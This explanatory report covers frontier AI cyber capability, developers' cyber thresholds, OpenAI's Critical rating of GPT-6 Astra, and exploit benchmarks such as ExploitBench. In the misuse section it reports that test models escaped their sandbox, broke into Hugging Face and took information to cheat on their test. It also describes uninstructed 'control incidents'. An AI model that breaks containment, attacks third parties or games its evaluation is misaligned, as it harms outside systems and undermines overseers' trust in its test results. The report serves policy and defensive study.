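# Cyber capability in frontier AI: how it is measured, safeguarded, released and assessed for national security

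## Cyber capability and why it serves both attack and defence

The cyber capability of an AI model is its ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and work through the steps of breaking into a computer network. The term also covers defence, since the same model can repair a flaw or spot an intruder's traces among thousands of harmless events. Interest focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and especially on their use as agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal in steps. For example, it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command.

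Much of frontier models' cyber skill comes from training that also serves other purposes. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno points out that developers train models heavily on code and that training favours abilities whose results are easy to check. A cyber operation also takes place entirely online, whereas someone who gets good biology advice from a model still needs a laboratory.

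A few organisations recur in this field. OpenAI develops the GPT models, Anthropic the Claude models and Google DeepMind the Gemini models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, set up in 2023, that tests the most advanced models, often before their launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the country's technical authority on cyber security and works with AISI on models that have cyber skills, as a GCHQ interviewee explained in BCS's *Securing the age of AI*. AISI's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal division that assesses the safety of new models. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),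 in line with an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### From flaw to patch

Suppose a small firm sells 400 public libraries a program that tracks book loans. When a reader opens the page listing her loans, the program checks that she has logged in, but its author forgot to make it check that the page is her own. Any reader can therefore see any other reader's loans. This oversight is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in its setup that lets people do what they should not be able to do. It has been there since the first version but has harmed nobody, because nobody has noticed it.

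Suppose a reader notices the vulnerability. If she, or someone less scrupulous, writes a few lines of code that use it to collect the loan records of everyone in town, that code is an exploit, which means working code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. The vulnerability is also a zero-day, because the firm does not know about it and so has had no days to fix it.

She writes to the firm. A programmer there reproduces the fault, adds the missing check, makes sure that it breaks nothing else, and publishes the corrected version, the patch. In the glossary of the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment of May 2025, a zero-day turns into a "known" or n-day vulnerability at the moment when the supplier issues a fix. (On that definition the flaw was still a zero-day while the programmer was working on it.)

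Four hundred libraries now have to install the patch. A library that does so the next morning removes the flaw, but one with no technical staff may not install it until the spring. Until then, the flaw is more dangerous than before, because the firm's announcement has made it public. Real attackers exploit flaws both before and after a patch is released. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed, and three more did so after the patches had shipped, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

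### The stages of an intrusion

A flaw in one program is seldom the whole of an attack. Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages, often called a kill chain, in which each stage depends on the one before:

- Reconnaissance: the attacker learns what systems the target runs, which of them face the internet, and who works there.
- First access: the attacker gets a foothold, perhaps on one employee's computer.
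- Gaining privileges: an ordinary account opens few doors, so the attacker looks for a way to acquire an administrator's powers.
- Moving through the network: from the first machine the attacker reaches others, until one of them holds what the attacker came for.
- Reaching the objective: the attacker copies the data, locks it up for ransom, or stops the machinery.

Most cyberattacks have never required exceptional skill. The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 traced 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes of first access. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* lists these as flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and flaws in remote-access services. Many attackers still get in through default passwords and outdated equipment.

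Attacks depended on scarce experts at particular points. Finding a flaw that nobody else knew of (a zero-day) and building a reliable exploit for it took months of specialist labour, as did getting through a well-defended network, where every site differs and a clumsy step raises an alarm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls such points bottlenecks. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to look for the ones that a model would remove. Nearly every developer the Forum surveyed treats the discovery of zero-days as a major sign of danger. The NCSC likewise expected AI to have its most significant effect by helping to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

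A capable model therefore makes a rare skill common at the chain's bottlenecks and reduces the effort that routine work takes elsewhere. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, emphasises the routine work, saying that AI is exposing gaps left by years of neglect.

### Why one skill serves both sides

Until the library reader noticed the flaw, she had done exactly what a thief would have done, because finding the flaw is the first step in both attacking the program and fixing it. Writing an exploit can also serve both purposes. The firm's programmer wants a working demonstration of the flaw to confirm that it is real, and later to confirm that the patch closes it.

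Removing a model's ability to recognise vulnerabilities would make it useless for defence as well as attack, so a developer cannot simply train out the dangerous part. The wording of a request also reveals little about its purpose, since a program's owner and an attacker could both ask a model to "find the weak points in this program". The difference lies in who is asking, whose system it is and what they do with the answer, and a model usually has little information about these things.

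AI cyber capability has practical defensive uses. According to CSIS, automated systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that agents can also sort the alerts that overwhelm security teams, write rules for detecting new attacks, and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error.

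After a flaw is found, though, attackers and defenders have different work to do. An attacker needs only one organisation that has not yet fixed it. Defenders have to write a patch, test it and install it everywhere, including on industrial equipment that is hard to update. Access to AI tools is also uneven. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that do not. Horne nonetheless thinks the long-term outcome could be good if technology suppliers adopt these tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. The argument for his view is that if a supplier finds and fixes a flaw before selling a program, customers never need to patch it. But this would help new software sooner than it helps the old software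 that hospitals and power stations run on.

### The race between patch and exploit

Google's threat researchers track the mean time to exploit, which is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 for 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation begins, on average, before the patch is released.

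The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it does not describe the typical flaw, which attackers may never exploit. It is also poor evidence about AI, because defenders were already falling behind before capable models arrived. The average fell by seventy days between 2018 and 2025, and sixty-four days of that fall had happened by 2024, when AI agents were only beginning to find flaws in real software.

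If an exploit for the library program appears seven days before the patch, a library that installs the patch on the day of its release is exposed for seven days, and one that takes a month is exposed for thirty-seven. Prompt installation prevents the extra thirty days of exposure, but preventing the first seven requires a defender to find the flaw before the attacker does. This is the strongest reason for giving defenders early access to capable models.

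Finding flaws early also gives defenders more patches to install. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws across all kinds of software, Computer Weekly reported. An organisation that needs a month to install ten patches will not manage two hundred in the same time, and attackers can use each patch it has yet to install to find a flaw in its systems.

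A criminal seeking money has little reason to attack a target if the attack costs more than it would bring in. Suppose that breaking into a small clinic takes £20,000 worth of skilled labour and that the clinic would pay a ransom of £5,000. If a model cuts the cost of the attack to £500, that clinic and every clinic like it become worth attacking. Meserole made this point about water, energy, healthcare and local government, where weak defences had long gone untested because the targets were not worth an expert's time. In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the work of finding flaws and engineering exploits from months to hours. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate has concluded that costs are falling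 so fast that defenders can no longer assume hostile actors will lag many months behind the frontier.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

Cyber capability poses two kinds of danger, which call for different precautions. One is misuse, in which a person directs a model against a victim. According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents at several stages of the attack chain, and fairly unskilled criminals have made money from ransomware that AI wrote for them. Uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available, depends on who is using it. A state agency with its own exploit writers may gain little from a model that makes a novice dangerous.

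The other danger is unauthorised action, in which the model attacks something although nobody told it to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In October 2026 three American agencies, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published guidance on such events, which they call control incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* analyses the guidance. A control incident differs from an ordinary security incident, in which a computer system is the target, because the AI system is its source. The agent must have taken significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor any adversary directed. If an agent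 obeys instructions that an outsider planted in material it reads, the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

An attack that a model carries out entirely alone is still misuse if a criminal ordered it. The distinction between misuse and a model acting without such an order matters because each needs different precautions. Refusing harmful requests and checking customers' identities can hinder a criminal, but they do little about a model inside its developer's own laboratory, where no customer has asked for anything. A sealed test environment does nothing about a criminal with a paid account. After the incidents of summer 2026, Whitehouse called for real-time oversight and said in an NCSC statement that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

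### From assistants to autonomous systems, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* described AI as an aid that could help defenders sort alerts and spot malicious emails. That summer an AI agent in a DARPA contest found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, without human help. In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" because skilled people would still need to be involved. By August Google had reported about twenty vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep agent, and that autumn researchers described malware that used AI models to obtain new functions while it ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* noted that in spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public while software vendors used it to fix their products.

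Meserole told Congress in June that none of this was a sudden jump, since the latest models were close to a trend that forecasters had projected a year earlier. On 1 December 2026, AISI called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow. Two OpenAI models had taken control of a hardened, simulated company network. One was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already rated Critical for cyber capability. AISI gave the models an objective but no route to it, and they devised new techniques along the way, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran without their safeguards, and no human defenders opposed them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC's 2025 forecast was about real-world attacks,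 so a simulation cannot refute it. But the forecast rested on the expectation that skilled people would have to stay involved, which did not hold on that network.

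## How developers decide that a model's cyber capability is dangerous

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards to a model or withhold it. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and account checks, that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. The large AI companies publish their thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. They promised to do so in the Seoul commitments of 2024, and laws such as California's increasingly require it (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

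### From threat model to decision

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause harm and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to begin with the worst plausible outcomes, using past disasters such as the 2017 NotPetya malware as a guide. Developers then write out a scenario in detail and ask at which stage the attacker would get stuck without help. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a regional water company. It can buy stolen passwords and send convincing emails, but none of its members can write an exploit for the control system. Help with emails would add little, but a model that could write the exploit would let the gang complete the attack, so the developer should test for exploit writing.

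Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet five conditions, and it judges that cyberattacks meet all five. There must be a plausible way for the model to lead to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

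After defining a threat model, the developer sets a threshold and tests its AI model against it. The results are seldom clear-cut. The Forum lists abilities that together suggest a model has reached a serious threshold: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining privileges inside a network, and autonomously attacking a hardened target. For each ability, the developer asks whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. But the Forum found no agreement on which combination of results is enough to show that a model has reached the threshold.

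Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one. A model that fails a simple exercise is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that passes may still fail against a real network. Even a failure can mislead, because the model might have done better with different tools or instructions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework also says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards for each model. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

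The argument for releasing a model has changed as models have improved. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for a cyber safety case in which the developer derives test tasks from its threat models and argues from the results that the model cannot do serious harm. OpenAI was still reasoning this way in April 2025, when it wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cyber capability, the lower of its two thresholds. Since then its case for release has had to rest on safeguards, which is harder to establish because it needs evidence that determined users cannot get dangerous help from a model capable of giving it.

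### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum compares four things to which a developer can attach a threshold:

- Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model. This is the easiest to measure, but more computing does not always make a model more dangerous.
- Risk, stated as a probability or an amount of harm, for example a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a billion-dollar attack. This expresses the concern directly, but nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably.
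- Capability, meaning something the model can do, such as writing a working exploit for an unknown flaw. Developers can test this, although they have trouble choosing tests that track the danger closely.
- Outcome, meaning a whole scenario, such as the takeover of a well-protected company network, and the model's contribution to it. This connects the model to real harm, but realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write and to test.

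Most companies use capability thresholds for cyber risk. The Forum suggests that developers could use compute as a first filter, then compare the model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. Compute works as a first filter because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. However, a small model trained specifically for hacking could use too little compute for the filter to catch it.

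### The companies' thresholds

The table lists the thresholds of six developers. The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the versions that Anterola and colleagues examined in July 2026. Those for Meta, Amazon and Microsoft follow the wording that the Forum recorded in January 2026.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating either complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Capability |
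| OpenAI, Critical | Either finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and writes working exploits for them without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal | Capability |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome (the Forum classes it as capability) |
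| Meta, Cyber 1 | Takes over, automatically, a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | Outcome |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Outcome |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | Outcome |
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material uplift, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Capability |
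| Microsoft, High | Gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Capability |
| Microsoft, Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets | Capability |

A threshold has little effect unless crossing it obliges the company to act. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model's own unauthorised behaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

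Anthropic has no binding cyber threshold. The Forum's January table still listed one, called "Cyber Operations", but it had never committed Anthropic to much. Anterola and colleagues report that in an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic described the capability but said that neither the exact threshold nor the required safeguards were clear yet. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test its models' cyber skills but did not commit to acting on the results.

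Two releases in April 2026 showed the practical difference. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, published its test results and started an access programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still withheld the model from the public, but without a threshold outsiders could not know in advance what the company would do, or hold it to that.

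In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, according to Anterola and colleagues.

California's law gives these documents some legal force because it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, though not for falling below a standard shared with other companies. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that counts under the law. Its top cyber tier is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it commits OpenAI to not deploying the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. The explicit promise to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as covering practices that may go beyond the law.

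### What the thresholds leave undefined

Most of the frameworks share two concerns, that a model could enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks and that a model could carry out a complete attack with no human help. The Forum sees this as an emerging consensus. The consensus is loose because the companies have not settled what the main terms mean.

The thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. Those words don't settle whether it would be enough for a model to let a novice finish in two days an intrusion that would otherwise take ten. The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. Amazon compares the model with publicly available research and tools, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify a comparison. If rivals have already released equally capable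 models, and these count as public tools, a new model might provide no uplift by Amazon's measure but a great deal by Google DeepMind's.

"Hardened" raises a similar problem, since the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security practice. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target the company. On one reading, they planned and carried out an attack from a high-level goal, which comes close to the second condition for Critical. OpenAI did not designate any of the models involved as Critical. Whether it should have depends on whether the target was "hardened" and the strategy "novel".

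Most of the frameworks also contain little about skilled state attackers. Microsoft's Critical level, which mentions well-resourced experts, is an exception. The usual reason for concentrating on novices is that experts gain less from a model. But a state team that can already break into a power grid may be limited by how many experts it has, and a model that does their work could let it attack twenty grids instead of one. The Forum acknowledges that such groups could do the greatest harm, but leaves open how to weigh a little help to thousands of novices against a lot of help to one group.

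### The Astra decision

The most fully documented use of a cyber threshold is OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

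OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it was sure whether the model's cyber capability was dangerous. It stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored all use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

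OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current *Preparedness Framework*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules while applying them, though it judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical.

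The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI cited three kinds of evidence:

- A public benchmark. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Critical concerns unknown flaws, so this was indirect evidence. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have met the answers in its training data.
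- A private benchmark. To reduce that problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days.
- Assessments led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined them into working exploits that could take control of a computer.

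The zero-days and the expert assessments are directly relevant to the first condition for Critical, but they do not match its wording exactly. The condition refers to "many" hardened systems and to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI described results on a few pieces of software and did not say in the announcement how much the experts had guided the model. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, so it was reasonable to infer, though not directly shown, that Astra could also break less well-defended systems.

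Either condition is enough, so OpenAI did not need separate evidence for the second, and it offered none. In AISI's December 2026 result, Astra took over a hardened simulated network after receiving only an objective. That result supports the second condition better than anything OpenAI cited in September.

The designation required OpenAI to guard against misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model, both during development and after release. Some work could continue. OpenAI had continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run it had paused. The *Preparedness Framework* allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified controls that the company itself judges adequate.

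OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. In November the company gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A Critical rating has delayed and restricted releases but has not prevented them.

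### Proposals for measurable thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can compare and check. They start from expected harm, the average damage that a type of attack causes in a year. For each type of attack, *j*, the formula is:

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

N_j is the number of attempts a year, P_j is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h_j is the average harm of a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on small clinics, 2% succeed, and each success costs £50,000. The expected harm is £10 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to £22.5 million, so the model has added £12.5 million. The model's total effect is the sum of these differences over all types of attack.

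This total is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and alter. If vetting reduced exposure to a tenth, the added harm in the example would be £1.25 million.

Every stage of the kill chain has to work for an attack to succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. An attacker who has an 80% chance at each of three stages and a 10% chance at a fourth succeeds about 5% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 80% increases this to 41%, while raising one of the strong stages to 100% increases it to only 6.4%, which is the mathematical reason for concentrating on bottlenecks.

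Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that the world loses $500 billion a year to cybercrime, and calculate that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added losses below $1 billion, a figure they take from California's law, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

These figures are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and they count the benefit of AI to defenders as zero. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Excluding these attacks would still leave about $18 billion. The $68 billion is not directly comparable with the billion dollars in California's law, because the law refers to a single incident and the $68 billion is a sum over a year, which could come from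 many small thefts without any catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as a rough reference. The calculation is more useful for identifying what nobody has measured well, especially how often vetting lets an attacker through.

Their proposed thresholds do not depend on the dollar figures. They suggest a series of minimum thresholds, or floors, for every company, though each could set stricter ones. The floors rise from multi-step operations with human help, to autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities, to autonomous intrusion into hardened targets. A model reaches the lowest floor when it can complete a full attack on a particular simulated company network. The test specifies the software around the model and sets a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), because models succeed more often with a larger budget.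 GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both reached this floor in April 2026, so a shared rule would have required both companies to have enhanced safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues try to keep one lucky run from triggering their rule by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts is enough, because it already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 1% would fix this in a test of that size, since it would take two successes. A larger problem is that they give a precise trigger only for the lowest floor, which leading models have already passed.

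Their harm model also treats each type of attack as separate, although passwords stolen in one attack can make the next one possible. They recommend that a more mature version represent such links in a causal graph. In a Bayesian network, which is one such graph, each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model can exploit hardened software, and each link states how one thing changes the probability of another. New evidence updates the probabilities throughout the network.

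Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. The model passes a public test that a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time. A model without it would pass 30% of the time, because it may have memorised the answers. The probability rises to 43%. The model then passes a test made of new problems, which a model with the ability would pass 80% of the time and one without it 5% of the time, and the probability rises to 92%. The second test changed the estimate more because memorised answers could not explain the result. OpenAI built a newer benchmark for Astra for the same reason.

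The calculation assumes that the two tests provide independent evidence. If both used flaws from the same browser, the network could include that connection and give the second result less weight. A company could then define its threshold as a probability, for example by adding safeguards whenever the chance of the dangerous ability exceeds 10%. Experts would still have to supply many of the numbers, but others could see and dispute each one.

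### Whether developers can grade themselves

In nearly all these decisions, the company that sells the model also chooses the tests, interprets the results and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a crucial source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). This gives it reasons to rate a model either too low or too high, since a Critical rating delays a product but also advertises its power to security customers. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often use private tests, which outsiders cannot check, and that a weak threshold at one company puts pressure on the others to match it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

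In the companies' defence, a developer can test a model while it is still in training, long before outsiders usually have access. OpenAI also gave Astra its highest rating even though doing so meant delay and restrictions on sales. It has since opened itself to more scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

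This reply answers only part of the objection. Self-grading is most likely to fail when a model is close to a threshold and a lower rating would let the company release it on time. Astra was a fairly clear case, with new zero-days as evidence, so the decision gives little evidence about what OpenAI would do in a close one. The embedded assessors are due to examine alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, so their work does not directly check the capability rating.

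Outsiders can already check some capability claims by running standard tests on simulated networks, as AISI does. Claims about safeguards are harder to check because the company holds the evidence, such as how often a false identity gets through vetting. Anterola and colleagues therefore consider their lowest floor verifiable now but not enforceable until a public body can demand that evidence and penalise a company whose claims do not hold up.

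## Measuring vulnerability discovery and exploit development

Nearly every cyber threshold includes finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. Evaluators usually test these skills separately from complete attacks on a network, because a small test costs less to repeat and its failures are easier to explain. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests used to compare models.

### How a test works

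An evaluator can make a test from the library program described earlier, whose author forgot to check that a loans page belongs to the reader who opens it. The evaluator installs the program on an isolated machine, creates some fictional readers and hides a random string among one reader's loans. The model gets another reader's login and is told to find the string. If it submits the right string, it must have read a page it wasn't authorized to see, so a short script can mark the test without human judgement.

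Besides a target program, the model needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A simple scaffold only passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results, while an elaborate one may add security tools and divide the work among several copies of the model. The evaluator also sets a budget, which may limit tokens, turns or time.

What a pass means depends on the task description and on how the evaluator counts attempts. If the description mentions the loans page, the model only has to exploit the flaw; otherwise it has to discover the flaw too. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of three. If the evaluator gives it three attempts and counts the best, it passes about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). That is a fair measure if the concern is an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how reliably the model succeeds on a single attempt.

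Evaluators often prefer safeguards-off testing, in which they disable a model's cyber safeguards to learn what it could do rather than what the public can get it to do.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

The library test is a capture-the-flag task, named after contests in which human hackers hunt for hidden strings, or flags. AISI has a large set of such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a particular skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code.

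*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The difference is too small to show which model is stronger, but people were surprised that a rival reached a similar score so soon. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but AISI published GPT-5.5's results about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

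Tasks like these are easier than real work partly because somebody built the target with a solution in mind, so there is always something to find. The best models have also begun to solve almost all of them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 20 of the company's 22 short challenges at least once. Its average success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, or avoiding detection, the two models were almost level at 52% and 51%, so a gain in one cyber skill doesn't guarantee a gain in the others.

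### ExploitBench

Many benchmarks count an exploit as successful once the model crashes the target. But a crash is an early stage of an exploit, and the difficult work comes after it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides the work into 16 steps and checks each one separately.

Lee and Brumley tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Chrome and several other browsers that runs the code in web pages. Google defends V8 heavily, and for each of these flaws it has offered $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit. Lee and Brumley left all the usual defences on. They gave each model the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch, so the model did not have to find the flaw itself. Each run could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. A step counted if the model reached it in any of three runs.

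V8 keeps web pages' data in a sandbox, an enclosed area of memory that limits the damage a flaw can do. The table covers five of the nine models, all tested in May 2026 with the same plain scaffold. It shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran code of its own choosing |
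|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that stopped at the second stage would have shown GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview, with 27 flaws against 37. At the last stage, GPT-5.5 had 0 and Mythos Preview had 18. In one of its successes, Mythos Preview completed an approach that Lee and another exploit writer had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

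An exploit that passes ExploitBench is not yet a usable weapon. It works on one fixed version of V8, but an attacker often doesn't know which version a victim is running and also has to get past security software. Lee and Brumley left both problems out.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploit writing on a wider range of software. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw, but does not receive the patch. It has two hours to turn the input into an exploit that captures a hidden flag. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 cases. One agreed with the experts on all 58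 and the other on 56.

In the main runs, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

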